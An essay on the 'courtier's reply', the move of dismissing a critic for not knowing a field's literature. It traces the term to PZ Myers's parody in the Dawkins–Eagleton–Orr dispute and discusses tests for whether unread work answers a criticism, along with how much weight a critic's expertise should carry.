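# The courtier's reply: dismissing critics for not knowing the literature

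## Where the name comes from and what it accuses people of

A chemist says that homeopathic remedies cannot work, because makers dilute many of them until none of the original substance remains. A homeopath answers that the chemist has never read Samuel Hahnemann's *Organon*, the founding text of homeopathy, and could not say which remedy suits a restless patient or a sluggish one. That may all be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the homeopath has not pointed to anything, in Hahnemann or elsewhere, that explains how a remedy with none of that substance in it could cure someone.

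To make a courtier's reply is to reject a criticism because the critic has not studied the field, without showing what in the field answers it. The American biologist PZ Myers coined the name in December 2006 on his blog, Pharyngula, during a quarrel over Richard Dawkins's book *The God Delusion*. People now also use "That's just a courtier's reply" as an accusation, which can be false. The criticism that provokes the reply usually concerns a claim on which the rest of a field depends, such as homeopathy's claim that extreme dilutions heal, the claim that God exists, or the claim that the emperor is dressed in "The Emperor's New Clothes", the story from which Myers took his courtier.

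### The emperor's cloth

Hans Christian Andersen published "The Emperor's New Clothes" in Danish in 1837. Two swindlers come to the court of a vain emperor and offer to weave a cloth that is invisible to anyone who is stupid or unfit for office. Short versions tend to keep only the condition about stupidity. *Williams on Dawkins* (2010), a reply to another writer's use of the fable, describes almost everyone pretending to see the clothes for fear of seeming stupid. The Sisters of the Church's *Ballad of the Emperor's New Clothes* keeps the condition about office, and only people "fit for their job" can see the suit. That condition matters just as much at a court, because an official who admits to seeing nothing gives the emperor a reason to dismiss him.

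In Muir's English text of *The Emperor's New Clothes*, the officials praise an empty loom. The swindlers cut the air with large scissors, sew with needles but no thread, and pretend to hold up trousers, a jacket and a cloak "as light as spider webs". The emperor gives them medals and walks in procession through the town, where the crowd admires his outfit until a child says he has nothing on.

Ordinarily, if several people look at a loom and see no cloth, that is good evidence that there is no cloth. Under the swindlers' condition, anyone who reports an empty loom only proves himself a bad judge of cloth. His report is therefore dismissed, and nothing that anyone sees can count as evidence against the swindlers.

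### The quarrel over *The God Delusion*

Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, published *The God Delusion* in the autumn of 2006. Its central argument, which he called the Ultimate Boeing 747, is that God cannot explain complicated things such as living bodies, because a being able to design them would have to be at least as complicated and would need the same kind of explanation. He concluded from this that God almost certainly does not exist.

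The literary critic Terry Eagleton reviewed Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* in the London Review of Books of 19 October 2006. He began by comparing Dawkins on theology to someone holding forth on biology who knows only the *Book of British Birds*. In the review's best-known passage, he wondered what Dawkins thought of the differences between Aquinas and Duns Scotus, two medieval theologians, on the theory of knowledge. He also asked whether Dawkins had read "Eriugena on subjectivity, Rahner on grace or Moltmann on hope". Eriugena wrote in the ninth century, Rahner and Moltmann in the twentieth. Eagleton asked whether Dawkins had even heard of them, or whether he thought, like a cocky young barrister, that he could win without knowing the other side's toughest case.

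The main answer to this was in print well before Myers wrote. In a letter in the 2 November issue, the philosopher A.C. Grayling argued that someone who rejects the premises of a set of views need not spend time on what others have built on them. A person who has concluded that the stars do not shape character has no reason to compare tropical and sidereal astrology. Charlie Gere of Lancaster University replied two weeks later that Grayling was free to ignore astrology because, as far as Gere knew, he was not writing a book about it. Dawkins, however, was writing a book about religion. Gere had a point, but a limited one. The author of a book against astrology would have to describe the practice accurately, but could refute it without taking sides between its schools.

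The other review, *A Mission to Convert*, was by a fellow biologist, H. Allen Orr (2007), who called the book "badly flawed" while allowing that its conclusion might be right. He complained that it did not seriously examine Christian or Jewish theology or try to follow philosophical debates about what religious statements mean. He contrasted William James and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had both struggled with belief, with the popular writers Dawkins preferred to cite. He also asked what made Dawkins feel he had the authority to write a book on religion.

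Orr's review appeared in The New York Review of Books of 11 January 2007, according to the heading of a later exchange of letters about it. Some secondary accounts instead give 1 March 2007, the date of the issue that printed the exchange. The review was available before its cover date, since a blog post of 27 December, *There Is Only One Theological Argument That's Worthy Of Serious Consideration. Mine!* (2006), quoted it at length. This early release explains how Myers could answer Orr on 24 December.

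### Myers's parody

Myers had been arguing with admirers of Eagleton's review since October, when he wrote in *A little more on Eagleton* (2006) that a passage they were circulating as a rebuttal showed only Eagleton's bias. His Christmas Eve post, "The Courtier's Reply", cited Orr's review as an example of the kind of argument he meant and answered it with a parody. The speaker in the parody is a courtier of Andersen's emperor, and Dawkins is the child.

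The courtier is exasperated by Dawkins's "lack of serious scholarship". He complains that Dawkins has apparently not read Count Roderigo of Seville on the exotic leathers of the Emperor's boots, or Bellini's *On the Luminescence of the Emperor's Feathered Hat*. Whole schools write treatises on the imperial wardrobe, he says, and every major newspaper has a section on imperial fashion. Dawkins even laughs at Lord D. T. Mawkscribbler, who argued that the Emperor must wear undergarments of the finest silk because he would never wear common cotton or uncomfortable polyester. The courtier allows that Dawkins's training in biology may help him recognize a naked man, but says it has not taught him "the proper appreciation of Imaginary Fabrics". He concludes that everyone should pretend Dawkins has not spoken until he has trained in the shops of Paris and Milan.

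The scholars are invented, but the list resembles Eagleton's in form, alternating names with refined topics. Each topic presupposes that the Emperor is wearing clothes. The Count, for example, can be right or wrong about the leather only if there are boots. Mawkscribbler is the only one who offers an argument, and he assumes that the Emperor is wearing something and asks what it is. Work of this kind is dependent literature, meaning that it takes the foundational claim for granted and studies what follows from it. Myers claims that no amount of it can answer someone who denies the foundational claim, so the critic's failure to read it is not a flaw in the criticism.

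That much is sound, but the parody also depends on the reader already knowing that the Emperor is naked. *The Courtier's Reply* (2011), a blog post that borrows Myers's title, points out that anyone can discover the king's nakedness by looking, which makes the supposed colour of the clothes irrelevant. With theism, what is relevant depends on which argument the critic is making. The 747 argument in *The God Delusion* concerns whether there is a designer at all, so Rahner on grace is probably beside the point. But Dawkins also attacks the Christian doctrine of atonement as vicious, and Eagleton objected that he had in mind a crude version that the Archbishop of Canterbury would reject too. Someone who calls a doctrine vicious needs to describe it correctly, and a theologian's account is evidence of what the doctrine is.

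Not all theologians write like the Count. Some write supporting literature, which argues for the foundational claim itself, and the parody has no character like them. The philosopher Edward Feser later made this his main complaint and called the evasion the "Myers shuffle".

Dawkins took up the parody within months. He wrote a new preface for the 2007 paperback, and The Times printed a version of it on 12 May. One objection he answered was that nobody can criticize religion without studying learned theology in detail. He joked that his surprise bestseller would have been a miracle if it had covered Eriugena, Rahner and Moltmann. He said that he would gladly have given up the sales if Duns Scotus had offered any hope of illuminating whether God exists, but that he needed to engage only theologians who treat that as a question rather than assume the answer. For the rest, he referred readers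 to Myers, whose parody he quoted at length in the book. He added that most people reject fairies and astrology without first studying the literature.

This position is more careful than the parody, because Dawkins accepts that he owes an answer to the supporting literature. But Scotus was an unlucky example. *The God Delusion in Paperback* (2007), a Christian blogger's annotated copy of the Times text, notes at this point that Scotus did take up the question and offered a cosmological argument for God's existence. Whether or not that argument is any good, Scotus belongs among the authors whom Dawkins had just said he must engage.

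Dawkins also quoted the parody in debate with Alister McGrath, a theologian who had published a reply to him called *The Dawkins Delusion*. Bethinking's *Richard Dawkins Debates Alister McGrath*, an account of their conversation in Oxford that year, does not mention the parody, but it records the attitude that made the parody useful to Dawkins. When McGrath spoke of religion as a force for good, Dawkins answered that he would not be moved even if religious people had done every good deed in the world, because he wanted to know one thing: "is there a God in the universe or not?" Most theology seems irrelevant to someone asking only that question, much like the writing about hats in the parody.

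### The reply, step by step

Without the costumes, the move has three steps.

1. A critic attacks the foundational claim of a field and gives a reason.
2. A defender lists works that the critic has not read, or training that the critic does not have.
3. The defender concludes that the criticism deserves no answer.

The missing step, between the second and the third, is to explain which argument in which of those works defeats the critic's reason, and how. A defender who does this has written an ordinary rebuttal, and the reading list serves as its citations. Even if the unread books contain a perfect answer, pointing to them without explaining that answer is still a courtier's reply.

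People who set out the courtier's reply in steps do not always put the gap in its reasoning in the same place. *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013) starts its outline with an atheist's argument against one conception of a god, such as the 747 argument. The critic then objects that the argument would fail against a more sophisticated conception. This is already better than offering a reading list, because it is a claim about the argument. If the critic then states the more sophisticated conception and shows that the argument fails against it, the critic has supplied the missing step.

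Eagleton partly explained what difference knowing the theology would make. Most of his review sets out the theology that he accused Dawkins of not knowing. On this view, God is what makes it possible for there to be any objects, not one more object in or beside the universe. Eagleton compared asking how God can speak to billions of people at once to asking why Tony Blair, if he is an octopus, has only two arms. If that view is right, an argument that treats God as an extremely complicated thing is directed at the wrong idea of God. But Eagleton then granted that all this might be "no more plausible than the tooth fairy", and insisted only that a critic has a duty to face a view at its most persuasive. The critic James Wood wrote to the London Review of Books that it would be fair to ask how Eagleton knew any of these things, and the review contains no good answer. It describes a better view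 for Dawkins to criticise but gives very little reason to think that view is true. The review is a courtier's reply where it brings up Rahner on grace and Moltmann on hope, because Eagleton never explained what difference reading them would make.

Orr's review is also mixed. Two of his objections to the 747 argument don't depend on whether Dawkins had read the literature. One was that philosophical reasoning without data cannot confirm a scientific hypothesis. The other was that asking "who designed the designer?" settles nothing, since it might be a brute fact that the universe comes from some transcendent mind. These objections may fail, but they address the argument. His complaint about neglected religious thought is weaker, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged it in The New York Review of Books. Dennett asked which highbrow thinkers Dawkins should have grappled with, and what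 in James or Wittgenstein would help. Orr replied that even a popular book must deal with the best thinking on its subject, and that a chapter claiming to show that God almost certainly does not exist had philosophical ambitions whatever its audience. He also said that he had mentioned C.S. Lewis because Lewis had already disposed of one of Dawkins's claims. For that claim, Orr did give a specific answer from the literature, but he named no thinker who had an answer to the 747 argument. In *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr*, Dennett noted that he had now asked twice what Orr was talking about.

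So the charge applies better to a particular argument than to a person or a whole review. Myers was right about one of Orr's arguments, but a reader who thought the parody refuted Orr's whole review would miss his two real objections.

The courtier's reply resembles two older faults in argument, the appeal to authority and the personal attack. An appeal to authority supports a claim, however weakly, by citing the people who hold it, as in "most theologians believe in God, therefore God exists". A courtier's reply only dismisses a critic, without supporting the claim. The two often occur together, and Issuepedia's *Courtier's reply* describes the defender as playing up his or her own authority. A personal attack concerns the critic's character or motive. Orr accused Dawkins of this when he complained that Dawkins attributed other scientists' friendliness to religion to their hopes of winning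 a large prize from the Templeton Foundation. Ignorance of a field bears more directly than a bad motive on whether a criticism is likely to be right, because somebody who has read nothing may easily have overlooked an answer published centuries ago. Myers's courtier, who wants Dawkins to train in Paris and Milan, asks for credentials as well as reading, and a critic can have one without the other.

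## Checking whether the unread work answers the criticism

Someone who has never read Rahner can still find out whether his work matters to an argument by checking five things. Checking them in order saves reading, because the first three often settle the matter.

### Step 1: state which claim the critic attacks

Whether an unread book answers a criticism depends on which claim the critic is attacking. Critics of religion attack several claims, and the philosopher Victor Reppert, in *The Courtier's Reply*, works out what each attack requires the critic to know. Someone who denies that God exists can probably ignore the difference between orthodox Christianity and Arianism, an early doctrine that made Christ a created being, but a critic who says that religion conflicts with science has to address attempts to reconcile the two.

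How much the critic claims also matters. John Loftus, an atheist and former Christian whose posts on the subject include *PZ Myers and the Courtier's Reply Again* (2011), points out that nobody fully understands all the religions they reject. He knows little about Hinduism but rejects it because he thinks it has not met its burden of proof. That is a good enough reason not to believe something, but an author who sets out to show that it is false has more to prove. When Loftus asked Reppert whether he too dismissed claims without fully understanding them, Reppert admitted that he didn't have time to be fair to everybody. But he thought that anyone writing a book to call other people's belief a delusion should study that belief first.

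Myers once skipped this step himself, according to the philosopher Eric Reitan in *A Case of Atheistic Fundamentalism?* (2009). A commenter on Myers's blog pointed out that *The God Delusion* also makes claims about the dangers of faith, and that some of Orr's complaints concerned theology relevant to those claims. Myers answered that the commenter had admitted to not reading the book, and told him to "toddle off". This was a courtier's reply because Myers did not say what in the book answered the point.

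### Step 2: sort the unread work

Dependent literature takes the foundational claim for granted, while supporting literature argues for it. You can usually tell them apart from a title, an abstract or a table of contents. A critic of the foundational claim usually doesn't need to read dependent work, such as the treatise on the Emperor's boots.

Work that assumes a claim can still support it if the work leads to a successful prediction that would be very surprising were the claim false. The parody obscures this exception. In 1905, for example, Einstein assumed that molecules exist and calculated how far they should jostle a tiny grain floating in water. Jean Perrin's measurements a few years later agreed with the calculation, and most of the remaining doubters accepted that molecules were real. A respondent who thinks the unread work has led to such a prediction should say what it was.

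When Feser complains of the "Myers shuffle", the supporting literature he has in mind is that of classical theism, the view of God he finds in Aristotle, Avicenna, Maimonides, Aquinas and others. *Oppy on Thomistic cosmological arguments* (Feser 2021) answers the philosopher Graham Oppy's criticism of Feser's book *Five Proofs of the Existence of God*. A critic who compares such a book to a treatise on hats assumes that God does not exist, which is the point in dispute.

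Eric, a commenter on Reppert's post, made the point that the parody assumes what is in dispute, crediting another blogger, and added that it does work between atheists. If Michael Ruse, an atheist philosopher, tells Dawkins to learn theology, Dawkins can answer that they both already see that the emperor is naked, but he can't say this to a theist. Even between atheists the answer has limited force, since Ruse might agree that there is no God and still think Dawkins's argument for that conclusion is bad.

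*The Courtiers start replying* (2015), a post on the blog Sandwalk, gives the opposite view, that sophisticated theology "begins with the premise that god exists". That is true of Rahner on grace but not of *Five Proofs*, which argues for the premise. Feser is therefore right to separate the two kinds of work, but the distinction proves less than he wants. A critic can't dismiss supporting literature on principle, but it may still be wrong, and Oppy, who has read *Five Proofs*, thinks that book is. In *The “one god further” objection*, Feser (2011) also says that without serious study of the Neo-Platonic, Aristotelian and Scholastic traditions a person's understanding of traditional theology is "simply infantile", but a critic with that poor an understanding could still have found a real mistake.

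Reitan makes a larger claim for theology, that it matters even where it contains no proof of God, because it interprets human experience as a whole. On his view, we should choose between theism and naturalism by comparing how well each makes sense of experience and guides our lives, and we can't do that without reading the best versions of theism. Some literature that seems to depend on God's existence would then support it, much as Perrin's measurements did for molecules. This is a good point against Dawkins, who concluded that God *almost certainly* does not exist, because a judgement of probability has to take in the evidence on both sides. It would not answer a proof that the idea of God contradicts itself. Reitan shows that theological work could support theism, but not that it does. His post recommends Schleiermacher and Lotze, two nineteenth-century German thinkers, without saying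 what in either of them makes theism fit experience better.

Some atheists dislike the charge too. In *Is the Emperor Naked?*, Damion Reinhardt calls it "an intellectually lazy conversation-stopper". He argues that Myers can't think theism is obviously false, since fewer than a tenth of Myers's countrymen agree with him and Myers has spent so much effort arguing against it. Reinhardt also asks for a real case in which the charge was a good answer to a defender of religion. The charge fails in the dispute he outlines, where the defender offers more than names. But some defenders offer only names, and Eagleton's question about Rahner on grace is the kind of example Reinhardt asked for.

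Jeffery Jay Lowder, another atheist, suggests in *The Courtier's Reply as Post-Theistic Attitude, Not Fallacy* (2014) that the parody is best understood as expressing an attitude. He asks theists to imagine that 80 or 90 percent of people believe something absurd, that scholars spend careers defending it, and that believers keep dismissing objections as unsophisticated. Anyone would get tired of this. Lowder still thinks it is a mistake to use the parody as a refutation, because some arguments for God deserve a serious answer. His reading explains why a weary atheist might decline to discuss religion, but it fits Dawkins less well because he started such a discussion himself.

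### Step 3: ask for the particular argument

The respondent claims to know the literature, so he should easily be able to say which argument in it defeats the criticism. Unless he does, the critic can't search for that argument without knowing what to look for.

Reppert shows that such an answer can be short enough to give without making anyone read a book. Some atheists say that they can refute any first-cause argument by asking who made God. Reppert replies that defenders of these arguments do not normally say that everything has a cause. In one version, the kalam cosmological argument, they say that whatever *begins* to exist has a cause, and that God did not begin. In Aquinas's argument from contingency, they say that contingent things, which might not have existed, need causes, while a necessary being does not. The atheist then has to drop the question or attack these premises, perhaps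 by asking why the universe itself couldn't be the necessary being.

In *MacDonald takes down Feser's theology* (2011), the biologist Jerry Coyne says Feser claimed that nobody could truly understand the cosmological argument without reading at least six books and seven articles, two of them by Feser. Coyne is hostile to Feser and may have made the demand sound worse than it was. But someone who has objected to one premise needs to know what is wrong with the objection, and can't learn that from a list of thirteen titles.

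Referring someone to a long answer is sometimes fair, though. A newcomer to an online forum who asks a simple question about personal identity may learn more from a link to one careful essay than from an improvised summary of it, even if the essay doesn't convince him. Such a reference is fine if it is to a particular piece and comes with a sentence explaining what the piece shows.

### Step 4: see whether the criticism survives a correct description

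Sometimes the respondent says that the critic has misunderstood the claim. The philosopher Stephen Law discusses this in *Miss the Target* (2018), named after a move he thinks some theists make. A theist makes this move if and only if they accuse atheist critics of having a crude understanding of what theists believe and suppose that this misunderstanding is enough by itself to show that the criticisms miss their target.

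Law describes two ways of making the move. The "juicer move" is named after an image used by the philosopher John Cottingham, though Law does not accuse Cottingham of making it. Cottingham compared some analytic philosophers to a person who knows strawberries only from a juice extractor, because they squeeze a few propositions out of a religion and discard the way of life that gave those propositions their meaning. A theist making the juicer move tells the atheist that "God exists" means more than he has grasped, whatever his objection is. In the "idolatry move", the theist complains that the atheist has added something to the idea of God, for instance by treating God as one more thing alongside the universe, and so has rejected only an idol.

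Law answers the juicer move with an example about fairies. Suppose believers define a fairy as a being with attributes x, y and z, and a critic has heard only of x and y. If the critic establishes that nothing at the bottom of the garden has both x and y, then nothing there has all three, so there are no fairies there and the critic didn't need to know about z.

Adding too much to the theist's view can be just as harmless, because a critic's mistake matters only when his argument depends on it. Suppose an atheist thinks that God is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and lives on a cloud. If he shows that nothing could be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, he has refuted the theist as well, and the cloud doesn't matter. But Law concedes that some critics do fail to refute the theist's view. An atheist who searched every cloud and found nobody would have refuted only his own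 idea of God.

A criticism also fails if the critic and the believer mean entirely different things. When Romeo says that Juliet is the sun, objecting that planets don't orbit her doesn't refute him. Law doubts that theism is often like this, because nearly all theists treat the existence of evil as at least a problem and try to explain it, whereas Romeo would see no need to explain why planets don't orbit Juliet.

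Dawkins's 747 argument is harder to classify than any of Law's examples. It depends on God being complicated, which classical theists deny. According to the doctrine of divine simplicity, which Feser defends, God does not *have* power and knowledge as separate features but *is* power and knowledge. Dawkins therefore seems to be criticizing a God that classical theists don't believe in, but he inferred God's complexity from something most theists accept, that God could design living things. A theist who answers only that God is simple contradicts Dawkins's conclusion without showing where the reasoning goes wrong. The theist would also have to explain how something without parts could design anything.

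Eagleton instead told New Humanist that for Aquinas, God the Creator is not a hypothesis about how the world originated, and that God "loved it into being". He added, "Now what that means, God knows". If God was never meant to explain anything, the argument that God is a bad explanation does not apply. But in the same interview he said that theologians do have an answer to why there is anything at all, which is "because of God". That sounds like an explanation, and Dawkins could ask the same question about it that he asked about the designer.

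### Step 5: ask whose belief the critic meant

An argument may succeed against what most churchgoers believe but fail against what a few philosophers believe. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the blog Common Sense Atheism, distinguished the courtier's reply from the "Not My Theology" reply, in which a believer says that the argument does not apply to his own view. Muehlhauser considered this second reply legitimate but perhaps beside the point, since an argument that fits other people's beliefs and not yours was probably meant for them. He also said that the millions of believers for whom Dawkins was writing had never heard of Rahner.

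The critic must also limit his conclusion to the views he has criticized. The atheist philosopher Keith Parsons had called the case for theism a "fraud". In *Response to Prof. Feser's Response (Part I)*, he told Feser that he had been thinking of "personalist" accounts, on which God is something like a person with supreme power and knowledge, and not of classical theism. This answers Feser, but it makes the original claim much narrower, and nobody could have guessed the restriction from the remark alone. In the post *inherit the windbags*, an agnostic complains more generally that people who bring the charge presume that less vulnerable forms of belief do not exist or do not matter.

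Defenders of academic theology often turn the comparison against their critics. Feser says that crude popular ideas of God no more count against classical theism than the idea that monkeys gave birth to humans counts against Darwinism. Eagleton, who admitted to New Humanist that his view of religion may be more sophisticated than many believers', said much the same about evolution and Marxism. A religious writer quoted by Coyne in *The week's worst defense of religion* (2010) objects that atheists compare believers who half-remember Sunday school with well-educated scientists.

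Defenders of theology are right that an idea should be judged by its best version. But the comparison between popular religion and popular misunderstandings of evolution is not exact. Someone who thinks that a monkey gave birth to a man has misunderstood a theory that biologists worked out, and would probably accept their correction. A churchgoer who believes that God listens to prayers and gets angry isn't trying to restate Aquinas, and might decide, on being told what Aquinas thought, that Aquinas was wrong. Popular religion is a subject in its own right, and an atheist may write a book against it, provided he doesn't claim to have refuted Aquinas.

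### An astrologer on house systems

A sceptic says astrologers can't read character from birth charts, because astrologers who tried to match charts with personality profiles in experiments did no better than guessing. An astrologer answers that the sceptic has never studied house systems. These are methods of dividing the sky at the moment of birth into twelve houses, which astrologers connect with parts of life such as money and marriage. Astrologers disagree about where the boundaries between houses fall.

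The sceptic is attacking the foundational claim that a chart reveals character. A manual comparing house systems depends on that claim, since its author assumes that the houses mean something and asks where to draw them. If asked for a particular argument, the astrologer could say that the experimenters used the wrong houses and that astrologers would succeed with the right ones. That would be a real answer, and a testable one. If he only repeats that the subject is deep, he is dodging the criticism.

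The sceptic may also wrongly think that astrology consists of the twelve sun signs in newspaper horoscopes. Correcting that mistake doesn't answer the criticism, because the experiment tested practising astrologers who had full charts.

The same astrologer might be right if the criticism were different. People often object that the signs of the zodiac no longer line up with the constellations they are named after, because the direction of the Earth's axis has slowly changed. Most Western astrologers use the tropical zodiac, which they measure from the spring equinox and not from the stars, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Sidereal astrologers do measure from the stars, but they correct for the change. Grayling was right, in his letter to the London Review of Books, that someone who rejects astrology need not compare these two systems, but someone who rejects it because the signs have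 shifted should have compared them first.

### Popper on natural selection

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for arguing that a scientific theory must be testable, wrote in 1976 that Darwinism was "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research program". His claim was about the theory's logic, which he had seen as close to a tautology: the fittest survive, and the fittest are the ones that survive. He was not denying that evolution had happened.

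If a critic says that natural selection can't be tested, a biologist who tells him to read more biology has to choose the reading with care. Much of evolutionary biology takes natural selection for granted and would not help, but some of it tests natural selection. In the sooty industrial districts of England, dark peppered moths had largely replaced pale ones, and biologists suspected that birds were eating whichever moths showed up against the bark. If so, birds should take more of the pale moths in sooty woods and more of the dark ones in clean woods. Experimenters released moths of both colours to find out. The result could have gone against the hypothesis, so this one experiment is enough to refute the claim that no test is possible.

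Popper's criticism also fails once the theory is described correctly. Biologists say that some inherited traits cause the animals that have them to leave more offspring, and this could be false of any given trait. Popper was criticizing the theory that biologists held, so he could not say that he had meant only some popular version, and the complaint that he had missed something was fair.

Popper withdrew the claim in the journal *Dialectica* in 1978, saying he had changed his mind about the theory's "testability and logical status". Pigliucci, Banta and colleagues write in *The Alleged Fallacies of Evolutionary Theory* that he did so after someone explained to him how much he had missed in a cursory look at the subject. But Popper himself said that some of the greatest Darwinists had stated the theory as a tautology, and that he had been following them. He still thought that natural selection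 was a successful research programme and that severe tests of it were hard to come by. If he was right about where he got the idea, reading more of the eminent Darwinists might not have corrected his mistake, but the evidence from the moths would have.

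## How much a critic's lack of expertise should count

The five-step test suits readers who can tell whether an answer works, and many can't. Someone who has never studied metaphysics may follow both Dawkins's 747 argument and a theist's reply about divine simplicity and still have no idea which is right. That reader has to decide whom to trust, and it would be odd to ignore that one side has studied the subject for thirty years and the other for a summer.

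### Credentials as evidence about an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about probability and artificial intelligence, explains how much weight to give a lack of expertise in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines that Arthur hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Knowing nothing else, Arthur sensibly thinks Barry's claim is 90 percent likely and Charles's 10 percent. Barry and Charles then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur understands the cases, Barry now has at best a small advantage.

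This is because an expert's opinion is indirect evidence. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts who know those arguments come to believe the claims. Arthur infers from Barry's opinion that a good argument probably exists. Once he has the argument itself, he no longer needs Barry's opinion as evidence that it exists. Yudkowsky writes this as P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

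He compares it to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 percent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because the sprinkler "screens off" the night. An argument screens off the expertise of the person making it in the same way.

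The equation holds only for someone who knows the whole argument and can judge every step, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody quite does. Judging some steps requires a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. A good authority is also more likely to know of evidence on the other side. A critic's ignorance of the field counts for something because the critic may have missed such evidence. It counts for less once a respondent who knows the field has looked for an answer and offered only a reading list.

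### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of the objections made by well-read critics are sound, and 6 percent of those made by critics who haven't read the literature. You check each objection as well as you can. You accept 90 percent of the sound ones, but you also accept 30 percent of the unsound ones because you don't know the subject well. A stricter checker would accept only 1 percent of the unsound ones. The results for every 1,000 objections from each kind of critic are as follows.

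| | Well-read critics | Unread critics |
|---|---|---|
| Sound objections | 300 | 60 |
| Unsound objections | 700 | 940 |
| Sound ones that pass (90%) | 270 | 54 |
| Unsound ones that pass your inspection (30%) | 210 | 282 |
| Chance that an objection you pass is sound | 270 ÷ 480 = 56% | 54 ÷ 336 = 16% |
| Unsound ones that pass a strict inspection (1%) | 7 | 9.4 |
| Chance that an objection the strict inspector passes is sound | 270 ÷ 277 = 97% | 54 ÷ 63.4 = 85% |

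If you can't inspect arguments well, an objection that looks fine to you is probably right if a well-read critic makes it, but probably wrong if an unread one does. Someone who inspects arguments strictly should believe an objection that passes inspection, whichever critic makes it. How much the critic has read is still some evidence, but the inspection provides so much that the critic's reading makes little difference.

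The example assumes that both kinds of critic make equally obvious mistakes. Well-read critics may make subtler ones, which would reduce their advantage.

The 6 percent figure also explains why a busy specialist might not open letters from critics who haven't read the literature. That is a reasonable use of his time, but it gives him no grounds for saying that a particular letter is wrong.

### When the field's own expertise is in doubt

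The example assumed that reading the literature makes a critic more reliable. In a dispute about astrology, the two sides disagree about that too. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether charts reveal character, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing arguments and what prominent people in the field think of them. An expert in the strong sense knows many truths about both, while a learned astrologer may be an expert only in the weak sense of knowing truths about the secondary questions.

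A diploma doesn't show which kind of expert its holder is. Goldman points out that the people who award credentials decide which methods and beliefs they consider fundamental, and give credentials to students who have mastered them. A diploma in astrology therefore shows that other astrologers approve of its holder.

Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their past records. A novice who can't judge the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. A defender who keeps answering a critic's arguments with reading lists does badly by that standard, though a practised debater can look like the better expert without being one.

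Relying on the number of experts who agree is also risky. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. A follower's agreement is extra evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. As an example of bias from interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to spot.

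Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something that the rest of us don't. The same goes for people who repair cars or cure patients, provided that the patients recover faster than they would have without treatment. A homeopath whose patients get over their colds in a week has not met that condition, because colds usually clear up in about a week anyway. Unfortunately, novices often can't look up an expert's record, and some questions, such as whether God is simple, never become easy to check.

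Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, doubts that Goldman's criteria can help anyone who already trusts the wrong people. Someone who distrusts climate scientists, for example, may say that nearly all of them agree because they copy one another. Scientists do rely on one another all the time, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much.

### Critics from other fields

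Dawkins is an expert in another field, which sets him apart from an ordinary novice. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of a trespasser, someone who is competent in one field and passes judgement in another where he isn't. Another example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires both enough evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that a trespasser who notices he lacks either should usually become less confident.

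Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, one of which is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He uses this defence himself against astrologers. He admits they have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he doesn't think their methods can establish their claims. A critic of a field's foundations can therefore be justified without joining the field. But Ballantyne warns that calling a field worthless is much easier than being right about it. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, but this is rarely true when the question is still in dispute.

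The third defence, which Ballantyne attributes to Dawkins, is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Dawkins could not see what expertise philosophers of religion had that scientists lacked. Experiments on learning suggest that skills often fail to carry over. In one, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same structure. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who has never studied jazz but says he can play like Oscar Peterson, a claim we would want to test by hearing him play.

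An outsider can still investigate a question, as long as he doesn't hold a confident opinion about it. He can also ask someone in the other field to test his answer. A critic who shows that a set of beliefs contradicts itself may not be trespassing. A chemist who objects to homeopathy isn't trespassing either, because how much of a substance survives dilution is a question for chemists. A homeopath might say the question belongs to homeopathy, which is why the economist Noah Smith asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that they also need to know how, and to whom, to defer.

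### Fields that only experts can judge

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes how outsiders can check a whole field. You can trust aeronautical engineering without understanding it, because planes rarely crash. Particle physics offers the public no such direct test, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

A cognitive island is a field where non-experts have no independent way to check who is an expert, so it takes an expert to recognize one. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and art. In such a field, people choose advisers using the same judgement they want advice about. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a moral adviser will probably choose one who makes him worse. Someone who already knows a little can do better, for instance by noticing that he keeps changing his mind after hearing a friend's arguments.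 But people who disagree deeply won't accept the same experts, so they can't use experts to settle their dispute.

Anyone can check an astrologer's predictions, but much of theology seems to offer outsiders no similar test. No practical result shows whether Rahner was right about grace, for example, although a logician who has never read him can check whether an argument for God's existence is valid. When outsiders can't test a field's claims, they learn little from a critic's lack of credentials in it, because they can't tell whether the people who award the credentials know the answers. They have no special reason to trust the critic either.

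### Whether expert opinion is good evidence at all

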